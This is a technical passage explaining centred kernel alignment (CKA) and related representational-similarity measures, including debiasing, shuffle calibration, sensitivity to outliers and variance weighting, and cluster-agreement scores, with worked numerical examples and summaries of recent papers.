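The paper suggests that standard CKA responds partly to a general structure in brain data, because shuffled recordings scored differently from random numbers. A simpler explanation is that the two differ in effective dimension. Shuffling the rows preserves the correlations between measurement points in the brain, whereas independent random numbers have no such correlations and so have a higher effective dimension. In a follow-up test, matching the random numbers to the mean and spread of each measurement point did not change the scores, which fits this explanation because the correlations were still missing.

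### The debiased estimator

Debiased CKA leaves out every comparison of an input with itself. Kornblith and colleagues added it in an updated version of their paper, using an estimator of HSIC that Song and colleagues had derived. The calculation needs at least four inputs:

1. Form the Gram matrices K and L, and set their diagonals to zero.
2. For each off-diagonal entry of K, subtract the sum of its row divided by n − 2 and the sum of its column divided by n − 2. Then add the sum of the whole matrix divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Leave the diagonal at zero, and do the same for L.
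3. Multiply the two adjusted matrices entry by entry, add up the products and divide by n(n − 3). This is the debiased HSIC of X and Y.
4. Compute the debiased HSIC of X with itself and of Y with itself in the same way.
5. Divide the result of step 3 by the square root of the product of the two results of step 4.

Step 2 replaces ordinary centring. The divisor is n − 2 so that every row and column of the adjusted matrix sums to zero even though the diagonal is zero. Centring the activations beforehand makes no difference. The factor n(n − 3) cancels in step 5.

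The result can be negative. Suppose X has one unit, with activation 1 for inputs a and b and −1 for inputs c and d. Y also has one unit, with activation 1 for two of the inputs and −1 for the other two. If Y is unrelated to X, the three possible splits are equally likely:

| Split made by Y | Standard CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| a, b against c, d | 1 | 1 |
| a, c against b, d | 0 | −0.5 |
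| a, d against b, c | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0 |

Standard CKA can't fall below zero, so chance agreement raises its average. The debiased score can be negative, which allows it to average zero when two representations are unrelated. A small negative score therefore means no detectable similarity, and rounding it up to zero before averaging over layers or samples would bring back some of the bias.

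Some bias remains in step 5. The debiased HSIC estimates are correct on average over random draws of inputs, but a ratio computed from them generally isn't. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased, so "debiased" is a more accurate name than "unbiased", although the literature uses both. The tests on random matrices suggest that little bias remains when the true score is near zero.

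### When the units are also a sample

Neuroscientists record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area, but debiased HSIC treats the recorded neurons as the complete set. The debiased HSIC of X with itself includes the squared covariance of each neuron with itself, which is always large. If the aim is to describe the whole brain area, these terms make the denominator of CKA too large and the score too low.

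In 2025, Chun and colleagues proposed a correction, which Xiong and colleagues describe and build on. The correction averages the debiased HSIC over all pairs of neurons in X, excluding each neuron's pairing with itself, and does the same for Y. The HSIC between X and Y needs no such exclusion, because the method assumes that the neurons in X and the neurons in Y are independent samples.

This correction is usually wrong for a before-and-after test on an artificial network. The researcher has every unit of the layer, not a sample that needs correcting. X and Y also contain the same units, which violates the assumption of independence. The numerator then includes each unit paired with its own later version, while the denominator excludes each unit paired with itself, so comparing a layer with itself would typically give a score above 1.

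Gröger and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data with independent columns. When the two representations shared a signal, the corrected scores were near the maximum and far above those from ordinary debiased CKA. A likely reason is that the correction removes noise confined to single units, because such noise averages out over an unlimited population of units. But a score meant to measure how much a layer's representation changes when noise is added to its activations should reflect that noise.

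Xiong and colleagues study an alternative to CKA that avoids the ratio altogether. They call it the centred kernel distance (CKD), and it measures how far apart the two centred Gram matrices are:

CKD² = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 HSIC(X, Y)

This formula first divides each Gram matrix by its number of units. Since CKD² only adds and subtracts HSIC terms, unbiased estimates of the three terms give an unbiased estimate of CKD². Xiong and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the estimate's variance, and this bound shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow. How fast it shrinks doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are, so natural images need not require far more data than simple patterns. In tests on image classifiers and recordings from monkeys, sampling about as many inputs as neurons was most efficient. Adding only inputs or only neurons eventually stopped helping.

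CKD depends on the scale of the activations. If a perturbation doubles every activation, CKA is still 1, but CKD is no longer zero because the entries of the Gram matrix quadruple. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this may be undesirable and do not recommend CKD over other measures. They also warn that the bootstrap, which estimates error by repeatedly resampling the data, is unreliable when CKD is near zero. An unchanged representation has a CKD of exactly zero, so the usual error bars would be unreliable when a representation survives a perturbation almost intact, which is the most important case for a test of persistence.

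### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

Shuffling can correct a score without any formula for its bias. Gröger and colleagues turn the shuffled control into a general procedure that works for CKA and other similarity measures:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired rows of X and Y.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including s. For a 5 per cent significance level and 200 shuffles, the critical value τ is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores.
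4. Compute the rescaled score (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and set it to zero if it is negative.

A rescaled score of 1 still means a perfect match, and zero means the original score was no higher than chance could plausibly produce. The procedure also gives a p-value, which is the share of the 201 scores (s and the 200 shuffled scores) that are at least as high as s. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/201, or about 0.005.

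The rescaling roughly undoes the inflation described above. In the example with 512 inputs and 4,096 units, a true CKA of 0.25 gives a measured score of 0.917, and unrelated data give 0.889. If the critical value τ is set to 0.889, the rescaled score is (0.917 − 0.889)/(1 − 0.889), or about 0.25. In practice τ is slightly higher than the average shuffled score, so the rescaled score is slightly too low. In simulations with 1,024 inputs, calibrated and debiased CKA agreed closely.

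For linear CKA, the procedure takes little compute because shuffling the inputs only reorders the rows and columns of L, so the program computes both Gram matrices once and reuses them. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old consumer graphics card.

The procedure assumes that all rows are interchangeable when the two representations are unrelated. Token rows violate this assumption because tokens from the same text resemble each other. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend either shuffling rows only within each group or shuffling whole groups. Shuffling tokens within each text tests whether X and Y have similar structure among the tokens of a text, while shuffling whole texts tests whether the same texts are alike in both representations.

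### Taking the best pair of layers

Researchers who compare two models often don't know which layers correspond, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest value. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above the average one. Deeper models can therefore look more alike simply because they have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated models made of random numbers, where the highest CKA was greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

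Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search for the highest-scoring pair of layers for every shuffle. They apply the same shuffle to all layers of the second model, score all pairs and record the maximum. The critical value comes from these maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum would not correct for the search, which would still favor pairs that scored high by chance.

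They used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), the idea that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when some process images and others text. They compared 204 pairs of one language model and one image model on 1,024 captioned images, with 0.19 to 8 units per input. The table shows how strongly a pair's similarity correlated with the capability of its language model.

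| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Much of the apparent convergence in linear CKA thus came from width and layer search, although a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. Both corrections matter because debiasing removes the effect of width but not that of the search. Debiased CKA still showed a clear trend until the calibration also corrected for the search.

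Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how often two models agree on which ten inputs are closest to a given input. Its chance level is about 0.01 for 1,024 inputs and doesn't depend on width, so calibration barely changed the trend. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge in their local neighbourhoods rather than in their overall geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the emphasis on local structure. It connects all inputs in each model's representation by the shortest possible network of links and counts how many links two models share. This measure covers the whole dataset and also showed convergence after the same calibration. The trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to agree. According to the paper, models increasingly agree on which inputs belong together, near or far, but much less on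 the distances between them.

A before-and-after test normally compares each layer with itself, so it doesn't involve searching for the best score. A researcher who scans many layers and reports only the highest-scoring one as evidence of persistence reintroduces selection bias.

### Better than chance does not mean unchanged

When Gröger and colleagues re-examined the 204 pairs, all scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. A language model and an image model can pass this test despite differing in architecture, training data and type of input. The versions of a network before and after fine-tuning share an architecture and starting weights and are compared on the same inputs, so they will pass almost regardless of what the fine-tuning did.

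Shuffling tests whether X and Y are related at all. Persistence requires more, because the difference between them must also be small. In the example above, the true CKA of 0.25 would be highly significant with enough inputs, although most of the geometry has changed. The p-value also shrinks as the number of inputs grows, even if the similarity stays the same, so it should never be used to measure how much of the representation has survived.

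The corrections are still useful because they make the size of the score meaningful. Debiased CKA estimates the same quantity at 500 inputs as at 50,000, but standard CKA does not. Whether a score of 0.95 is high enough depends on how much the score varies without the perturbation, which cannot be estimated from shuffled data.

A shuffled control can support a narrower claim than that a representation survives perturbation. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* reports that averaging a language model's states over its generated tokens increases their debiased CKA with image representations. To check whether averaging raises the score merely by reducing noise, the paper adds random noise to the averaged states. This lowers the score when captions and images are correctly paired but not when the pairs are shuffled, so noise reduction alone does not explain the gain.

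### How many inputs a stable score needs

Debiasing corrects the average of the score but not its random variation from one sample of inputs to another, which only more inputs can reduce. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) computes CKA between 64 image models on subsets of ImageNet, with 1 to 40 photographs from each of its 1,000 classes, to find how many inputs are needed before the scores stop changing. Linear CKA stopped changing at 10 images per class, or 10,000 in total. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which depends mostly on close neighbours, needed 30,000.

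The paper then compared six of the models on 500 random subsets of 10,000 images each. Linear CKA was stable across subsets for every pair of models. With the narrow kernel, the scores varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images per subset.

The figure of 10,000 is a reasonable starting point but not a general rule. With standard CKA, some of the change in score between small subsets comes from the bias shrinking as the sample grows, so a debiased score may settle with fewer inputs. Relying on sample size alone to reduce the bias can take far more than 10,000 inputs. For 4,096 independent units of equal variance, it takes about 78,000 to get the score of unrelated data below 0.05. The required sample also depends on the test, because distinguishing 0.98 from 0.99 takes a more precise score than ranking models.

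Using more inputs also doesn't remove CKA's dependence on the kind of input. In the same paper, this dependence was strongest for pairs of models with middling scores.

Researchers can check whether their score is stable by drawing random subsets of different sizes and plotting debiased CKA against the number of inputs. They should draw each subset without replacement. The ordinary bootstrap draws n inputs with replacement from the original n, so some inputs appear more than once. Some off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are then similarities between an input and its own copy, which debiasing does not remove. On average there are n − 1 such entries, almost as many as the n diagonal entries that debiasing sets to zero, so most of the bias returns. Duplicates in the dataset have the same effect and are worth removing first.

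If the rows are tokens, each subset should consist of whole texts. For measuring variation across texts, ten thousand tokens from 20 long documents may be little better than 20 independent samples. Sampling tokens individually would therefore make the score look much more stable than it is.

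## Changes that CKA misses and changes that it exaggerates

Linear CKA weights each direction of a representation by its variance, so the score can stay near 1 after a change that destroys usable information in low-variance directions. It can also fall near 0 when no usable information is lost. In the earlier worked example, setting the weaker of two units to zero left CKA at 0.994, while swapping the scales of the two units lowered it to 0.22.

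### Why small perturbations barely register

CKA is the cosine of the angle θ between two Gram matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. When θ is small, CKA is about 1 − θ²/2, with θ in radians. The angle grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation, so 1 − CKA grows with the square of that size, and halving a small perturbation cuts its effect on the score to about a quarter.

Usama and Chang state this as a bound. If E = Y − X is the perturbation of the centred activations, then for small E

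1 − CKA ≤ 2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖

plus terms of third order and higher. The bound follows in four steps:

1. The Gram matrix of Y is L = K + D, where D = XEᵀ + EXᵀ + EEᵀ.
2. For small E the last term is negligible. The other two together have a norm of at most 2√λ₁‖E‖, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of K.
3. Any part of D proportional to K changes the length of the list but not its direction. The rest turns it by at most ‖D‖/‖K‖, so θ ≤ 2√λ₁‖E‖/‖K‖.
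4. Therefore θ²/2 ≤ 2λ₁‖E‖²/‖K‖². Since λ₁ cannot exceed ‖K‖, and ‖K‖ = ‖XᵀX‖, the bound follows.

The published proof uses ‖X‖ where step 2 uses √λ₁. Using ‖X‖ makes the bound too loose to give the result, because ‖X‖² sums the variance along all directions and can be much larger than ‖XᵀX‖. With the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, the bound holds as stated.

The worked example shows how loose the bound is and how much CKA depends on where a perturbation acts. It has 100 inputs, 25 at each of (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), so unit 1 has a spread of 3 and unit 2 a spread of 1. The table gives 1 − CKA when noise uncorrelated with both units is added to unit 1, to unit 2 or to a third unit that was previously silent.

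| Spread of the noise | On unit 1 | On unit 2 | On a silent unit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.0034 | 0.0004 | 0.055 |
| 0.25 | 0.0068 | 0.0008 | 0.00002 | 0.014 |

Noise with a spread of 1 is as strong as unit 2's own signal and lowers the correlation between the unit's old and new activations to 0.71, yet CKA is still 0.98. When the noise is added to the silent unit, the first two terms of D are zero, and 1 − CKA scales with the fourth power of the noise's spread.

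Usama and Chang regard this flatness as robustness to small disturbances, and in their models larger perturbations did go with lower CKA. In a test of persistence it is a drawback, because differences between scores near 1 look smaller than they are. A CKA of 0.99 is an angle of 8 degrees, and 0.95 is 18 degrees. If the angle is reported instead, doubling the perturbation roughly doubles the measured change. Angles also obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between the first and last checkpoints of a training run can't exceed the sum of the angles between successive ones. However, converting to an angle doesn't correct the variance weighting.

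### Deleting the small components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much of a representation can be removed before CKA changes detectably. They deleted principal components from BERT's 768-unit last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and trained linear probes to tell positive from negative sentences to see what information was lost. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the average distance between models trained from different random seeds.

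| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By the time CKA showed a larger difference than a change of seed produces, only about 23 components remained and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

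The Procrustes distance comes from rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measuring the gap that remains. With both matrices scaled to a norm of 1, its square d² runs from 0 to 2, so 1 − d²/2 is a similarity between 0 and 1. When the perturbation only deletes components, both scores have simple formulas, in which λ is the variance along a component:

CKA = √(sum of λ² over the kept components / sum of λ² over all)

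Procrustes similarity = √(sum of λ over the kept components / sum of λ over all)

Linear CKA squares the variance of each component, so small components have little effect on the score. Suppose one component carries 30 per cent of the variance and a hundred others carry 0.7 per cent each. Deleting all hundred removes 70 per cent of the variance, but CKA between the original and the reduced representation is still 0.97, while Procrustes similarity is 0.55.

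Ding and colleagues want a measure to detect changes that matter and ignore those that don't. Projection-weighted CCA detected the deletions earliest but did badly at ignoring changes that don't matter. By that measure, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of a model with another seed than from any other layer of its own network. CKA could tell layer 7 of the other model from layers 4 and 10 of the same one. Procrustes distance could do so only for layers four or five apart.

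The 97 per cent figure also depends on the threshold. Retraining from another seed changes a network a lot, so only a very large deletion exceeds that change. Someone who prunes or edits a single trained network can compare the score with a baseline that varies much less, and would then detect smaller deletions with CKA.

Ding and colleagues then built a benchmark of 30,480 examples, in which they correlated each measure with differences in probe accuracy or in accuracy on unfamiliar data. CKA again did poorly on the subtask about deleted components, and CCA again did poorly on the one about layer depth, while Procrustes distance did consistently well. On one set of models, no measure predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data better than chance, so a behavioural test is still needed even if Procrustes distance replaces CKA.

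### A few inputs can hold the score up

Dominant inputs can hide a change just as dominant directions can. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from Nguyen and colleagues, who found that many of the later layers in very wide or very deep networks had a high CKA with one another. This appears as a bright block in a map of the scores for all pairs of layers. In a later paper, Nguyen and colleagues traced the block to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics, which had made the layers look as if they had all learned much the same representation.

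This can happen with the 100 inputs. Suppose no unit in representation X is correlated with any unit in representation Y, so CKA is 0. If we add a unit to each representation whose activation is 100 for one input, the same one in both, and 0 for the rest, CKA rises to 0.99. The positions of the other 99 inputs in X are still unrelated to their positions in Y, but the products that involve the distant input are much larger than theirs and dominate CKA.

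A researcher can check for this by leaving out the few inputs with the longest centred activation vectors and computing CKA again. If the rows are tokens and one position, such as a start-of-text marker, has activations many times larger than the rest, the score is worth reporting with and without that position.

### Moving some inputs far away

A dominant input has the opposite effect if it appears in only one of the two representations. Davari and colleagues prove a general result about this. Take a centred representation X, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs where they are, and move all the others by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

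ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/v × √D

where m is the mean position of the inputs that stayed, v is the average squared length of all inputs in X, and D is the effective dimension (Σλ)²/Σλ².

The formula arises because a large enough shift outweighs everything else in Y. The Gram matrix L then encodes only which inputs moved, and CKA measures how much weight K gives to the same split between moved and unmoved inputs. The direction of the move doesn't affect the result, and neither does anything else about the positions in X.

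A single outlier is the extreme case. After centring, moving one input away is the same as moving the other 99 the opposite way, so the first factor is 1/99. In the worked example, the second factor is 1 because every input has a squared length of 10, and √D is 1.104. The limit is therefore 1.104/99, or about 0.011. The table shows CKA approaching this limit as one input moves along a previously silent unit.

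| Distance moved | CKA |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.994 |
| 30 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.02 |
| No limit | 0.011 |

The inputs start about 3.2 from the centre. The score stays high when one input moves three times that distance, but falls sharply when it moves thirty times as far. The other 99 inputs keep their positions relative to one another throughout.

Davari and colleagues emphasise that the limit gets smaller with more inputs, since the first factor is roughly one divided by the number of inputs. But the outlier also has to move further to bring CKA down to about 0.7, from roughly 10 times the typical distance from the centre with 100 inputs to about 95 times with 10,000. A large sample therefore gives some protection against moderate outliers but not extreme ones.

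The theorem also covers shifts that don't affect a classifier's accuracy or margin. Suppose a classifier in the worked example separates the 50 inputs with a positive activation on unit 2 from the 50 with a negative one. If the positive group moves by 10 along unit 1, the classifier still gets every input right by the same margin, but CKA drops to 0.34, and it approaches 0.11 as the shift grows. If the inputs with a positive activation on unit 1 move instead, the limit is 0.994, because X already varies mostly along that split and widening it barely changes the pattern of similarities.

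In a real network, such a shift does not affect the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to its direction. Davari and colleagues also give an optimisation procedure that tunes a network towards a chosen map of CKA scores, high or low, with little change in what the network does. These constructions show that CKA can fail to track function, but they don't show how often it fails under pruning, fine-tuning or other ordinary perturbations.

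### Irrelevant activity

Added noise can lower CKA even when the original representation is intact. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, faced this problem while looking for new solutions to simple memory and decision tasks. They trained one recurrent network (a network that feeds its state back into itself at each time step) and then trained others with a penalty for resembling it. CKA would have made a poor penalty, because a network could lower it by keeping a copy of the old solution in some of its units and filling the rest with activity unrelated to the task.

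Their calculation assumes that X has k underlying dimensions and that Y contains a rotated copy of them, plus strong random noise in its remaining units. When the layer is wide and the noise is large, CKA is at most about √(k/n) for n inputs. With 10 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this limit is about 0.03, even though Y contains everything that X does. The 0.03 is itself small-sample bias, so debiased CKA would approach zero.

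Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalised a different quantity, the share of the variance in X that the best linear map from Y can predict. This share stays at 1 however strong the noise is, whereas predicting Y from X gives only k/n. When studying persistence, it is natural to predict the old activations from the new ones, since this tests whether the old representation can still be recovered.

In very wide layers, a linear map can fit any X perfectly, for the reason Kornblith and colleagues gave. Researchers therefore have to fit the map on some inputs, usually with a penalty on large weights, and score it on others.

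### A new geometry with nearly the same answers

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, looked for the largest drop in CKA that a trained network can undergo while still giving the same answers. Their method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how steeply an error rises as the weights change in each direction. The error in this case is the difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's on a fixed set of inputs. The search repeats two moves:

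1. Take a small step in the weights that lowers CKA with the original network, keeping to directions in which the error barely rises.
2. Correct the small error that remains with a few steps of gradient descent.

They applied it to a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and held its outputs fixed on 512 images of places. They minimised the highest CKA between any layer of the original network and any layer of the altered one, so a low score means that every such pair of layers is dissimilar. The weights changed by only 1.3 per cent in norm, and ImageNet accuracy dropped by less than 1 per cent. Yet by this score the altered network was less similar to the original than any of the seven trained models they used for comparison, and less similar than a transformer with random weights.

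Damage to the network does not explain the result. When Huang and colleagues added random noise to the original weights until accuracy fell by the same amount, CKA stayed above 0.98. Even when the noise was strong enough to reduce accuracy to chance, CKA stayed well above the value the search reached. These scores are maxima over all pairs of layers, so one well-preserved pair is enough to keep them high, though other layers may have changed more.

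The altered network also behaved much like the original on images not used in the search. Its individual predictions matched the original's about as often as, and generally more often than, those of networks whose last stage of training was repeated with another seed.

The low CKA score reflected a real change in the geometry of the representation. The overlap between nearest neighbours in the two networks also fell, although the search never targeted it. The pairs of images that the altered network placed closest together still resembled each other in content and colour, but no longer much in spatial layout. However, the low score does not show that the network had lost the ability to classify images.

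The search selects the rare directions that lower CKA, so it is better evidence of how far CKA can fall than of how far it typically falls. Huang and colleagues also ran it without steering in small recurrent networks, choosing flat directions at random. CKA with the original network then fell to about the level found between networks trained from different seeds. Some of the steered networks were less robust when their internal states were disturbed, even though they performed equally well on the usual inputs.

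Huang and colleagues also steered CKA upwards, raising the mean score between the same transformer and a larger model from 0.78 to 0.96. The transformer kept 96 per cent of its original predictions on the images that constrained the search. If a training procedure optimises CKA, directly or through a closely related penalty, the score is no longer independent evidence about the result.

### What a high CKA does guarantee

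A high CKA still limits how much K and L can differ, apart from scale. When L is rescaled to fit K as closely as possible, the norm of the remaining difference is √(1 − CKA²) times the norm of K. That is 14 per cent of K's norm at a CKA of 0.99 and 31 per cent at 0.95.

The same quantity limits what a perturbation can have erased. Suppose Y retains no trace of one principal component of X, in the sense that all of Y's units are uncorrelated with it. Then CKA can be no higher than √(1 − λ²/Σλ²), where λ is the variance of the missing component. Turned round, a component can have vanished completely only if its share of the total variance is at most

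√((1 − CKA²) / D)

| CKA | Mismatch of the Gram matrices | Largest share that could vanish, D = 20 | Largest share that could vanish, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 4% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 31% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.90 | 44% | 9.7% | 4.4% |

These limits apply to one component at a time. Several smaller components can vanish together, as the example with a hundred deleted components shows. If a probe decodes a property from a direction with 1 per cent of the variance, CKA can be 0.99 even when that property is completely lost.

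A small enough Procrustes distance guarantees a high CKA. Rotating Y does not affect CKA, so the E in the second-order bound can be the gap that remains after the best rotation. If this gap is a small fraction r of ‖X‖, then 1 − CKA is at most about 2r²√D. For example, a gap of 10 per cent in a layer with an effective dimension of 20 guarantees a CKA of about 0.91 or more. A high CKA gives no comparable guarantee about Procrustes distance, as the scores of 0.97 and 0.55 for the hundred deleted components show. It guarantees even less about CCA, which counts all directions equally.

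### How other measures score the same changes

The next table applies four measures to the 100 inputs. The first two rows show the changes from the earlier worked example. In the third row, one input moves by 100 along a silent unit. The fourth row shows the sideways shift of 50 inputs by 10, and the last adds noise with a spread of 10 to a silent unit. Only the change in the first row loses any information about X.

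| Change | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | CCA, mean squared correlation | X predicted from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 set to zero | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Scales swapped | 0.22 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| One input moved far away | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the inputs shifted | 0.34 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise on a silent unit | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |

Procrustes similarity also misses some changes and exaggerates others, but less severely than CKA. The last two measures are correct on every row, partly because the example has 50 times as many inputs as units. In a very wide layer, the researcher has to score both on held-out inputs. No single measure is enough for every question, so a sensible report includes CKA to compare the overall geometry and held-out prediction of X from Y to measure what is still recoverable.

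Researchers who want to keep using CKA can remove the high-variance dimensions and score the rest separately. They have to treat both matrices the same way, which they can do by regressing the inputs' positions along the large components of X out of every column of X and Y, then comparing the residuals. In the first row of the table, removing unit 1's pattern leaves nothing of Y, so the loss becomes obvious. In the second row, the residuals are proportional and their CKA is 1. Small components contain more noise, so the score for the residuals needs its own baseline.

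Standardising every unit to the same variance is simpler, and it helps when a few units dominate. It does little when the dominant direction is spread evenly over thousands of units, because those units already have about the same variance. Whitening goes further and gives every principal component the same variance. CKA between two whitened representations of equal width equals the mean squared CCA correlation, so it has the same weakness in wide layers.

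Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids variance weighting. Moving one of 100 inputs far away changes that input's own list of ten neighbours and the ten or so lists in which it appeared. The average overlap therefore falls by about 0.02 at most, whereas CKA falls by almost 1. But overlap does not measure distances, so two clusters can move apart, or one can double in size, without changing the score.

Local and global measures can give different results for the same network. Huang and colleagues also searched for altered networks with low nearest-neighbour overlap with the original. The search reduced overlap below that of every independently trained model in the comparison, while accuracy fell by a few points. When they mapped all the altered networks by CKA, those from this search clustered tightly near the original, but the same networks were widely scattered when mapped by neighbour overlap.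 CKA alone would have missed much of that reorganisation.

### Shesha and split-half stability

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, proposes a different kind of score, Shesha, which is computed from a single representation. Its main version randomly splits the units into two halves, uses each half to compute the distances between all pairs of inputs, and correlates the two sets of distances. A score near 1 means that the two halves have nearly the same geometry.

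In one experiment Raju deleted the largest principal component from synthetic data whose components shrink quickly. CKA with the original data fell from 1 to 0.27, close to the value of about 0.28 that the deletion formula above predicts, while Shesha fell only from 0.981 to 0.955. The deleted component held roughly 60 per cent of the variance, so a measure of similarity to the original ought to drop when it is removed. Shesha stayed high because it compares two halves of the damaged representation with each other rather than with the original, and those halves still agreed.

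A control in the current version of the paper does not support an earlier version's claim that results like this are evidence that Shesha picks up fine structure that CKA misses. Raju added noise only to the small components, outside the directions that explain 90 per cent of the variance. Weak noise left CKA above 0.999 and Shesha near its starting value, and stronger noise changed both. Whitening, which equalises the variance of all components, lowered Shesha from 0.98 to 0.50 before any deletion. Raju attributes this drop to amplified noise.

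Shesha also depends on the choice of axes, which the current version of the paper proves and treats as central. For example, if four inputs lie at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and each half contains one unit, the distances computed from the two halves have a correlation of −0.5. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the correlation is +0.45. The rotation doesn't change the distances computed from both units together, and CKA between the original and rotated versions is 1.

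This explains why, when Raju re-expressed image representations from real models in their 300 largest principal components, Shesha fell from 0.73 to −0.14 even though CKA with the original was 0.972. The earlier version called this damage that CKA missed. Much of the drop in Shesha may not be damage, because principal components are a new set of axes chosen so that no two are correlated.

Raju has also revised the claim that stability and similarity are unrelated. The earlier version based this claim on a near-zero correlation between Shesha and CKA across 2,463 configurations, which included language, image, protein and brain data. Raju no longer uses that figure as evidence, because it depends on the mix of transformations. The correlation was +0.75 for random projections, added noise and similar changes, and −0.47 for compression to principal components, and pooling them gives a number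 near zero.

He offers a training experiment instead, using image classifiers trained with different strengths of sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours weights when nearby weights also perform well. On CIFAR-100, CKA with the ordinarily trained network was 0.765 at the strongest setting, while Shesha rose slightly and accuracy hardly changed. But CKA had already dropped to 0.772 at the weakest setting, so most of the drop may be ordinary variation between training runs. Comparing two ordinary runs would show whether it is.

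Shesha can be computed on X and Y, before and after a perturbation, but equal scores do not show that the representation persisted. The perturbation could replace one geometry with a completely different one that is just as consistent across halves. A high score also did not predict resistance to corrupted images. Across 170 vision models, Raju found no relation between the two on CIFAR-100 and a weak negative one on CIFAR-10. The score is more useful to someone who plans to use only some of a layer's units. On five of six datasets, after Raju controlled for how well each model's features suited the task, models with higher Shesha had more consistent probe accuracy across random halves of the units.

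## Comparing cluster assignments with ARI and NMI

Cluster agreement can reverse CKA's ranking of the two changes in the worked example with 100 inputs. Setting the weaker unit to zero (change A) lowers the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to 0.49, while swapping the scales of the two units (change B) leaves it at 1. The result depends on how the researcher clusters the activations and which index they use to compare the clusterings.

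### From activations to a contingency table

The procedure has four steps:

1. Cluster the rows of X. This gives a partition, which assigns every input to exactly one cluster.
2. Cluster the rows of Y in the same way, or assign them to the clusters already found in X.
3. Count how many inputs fall in cluster i of the old partition and cluster j of the new one. These counts, written nᵢⱼ, form the contingency table.
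4. Compute a score from the table.

K-means is a common choice for the first two steps. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm searches for k centroids (cluster means) that minimize the sum of squared distances from each input to its nearest centroid.

With four clusters, k-means separates the four positions in the example into groups of 25. Change A leaves only two positions, (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so the new partition has two groups of 50:

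| Position before | New group at (3, 0) | New group at (−3, 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| (3, −1) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| (−3, 1) | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| (−3, −1) | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The row totals are the old cluster sizes and the column totals are the new ones. Building the table takes one pass through the data, because each input adds 1 to a single cell.

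Fränti (2026) points out in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* that the number an algorithm gives a cluster is arbitrary. K-means usually starts from random positions, so the same group of cat pictures might be cluster 1 in one run and cluster 3 in the next. Comparing the numbers input by input could then show no agreement between two identical partitions. Renaming clusters only reorders the rows or columns of the contingency table, and ARI and normalised mutual information (NMI) add up terms over all the cells, so the order doesn't affect them. Each input must still be matched to itself across the two partitions.

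### Re-clustering or keeping the old centroids

Re-clustering Y tests whether the same groups of inputs still form clusters in the new activations, even if the clusters have moved. Assigning each row of Y to the nearest centroid from X tests whether the groups are still near their original positions. The next table compares the two methods on the 100 inputs, using four clusters.

| Change | ARI, re-clustered | ARI, old centroids | Inputs that keep their old centroid |
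|---|---|---|---|
| Scales swapped (change B) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Shift of all inputs by 10 along unit 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 50% |

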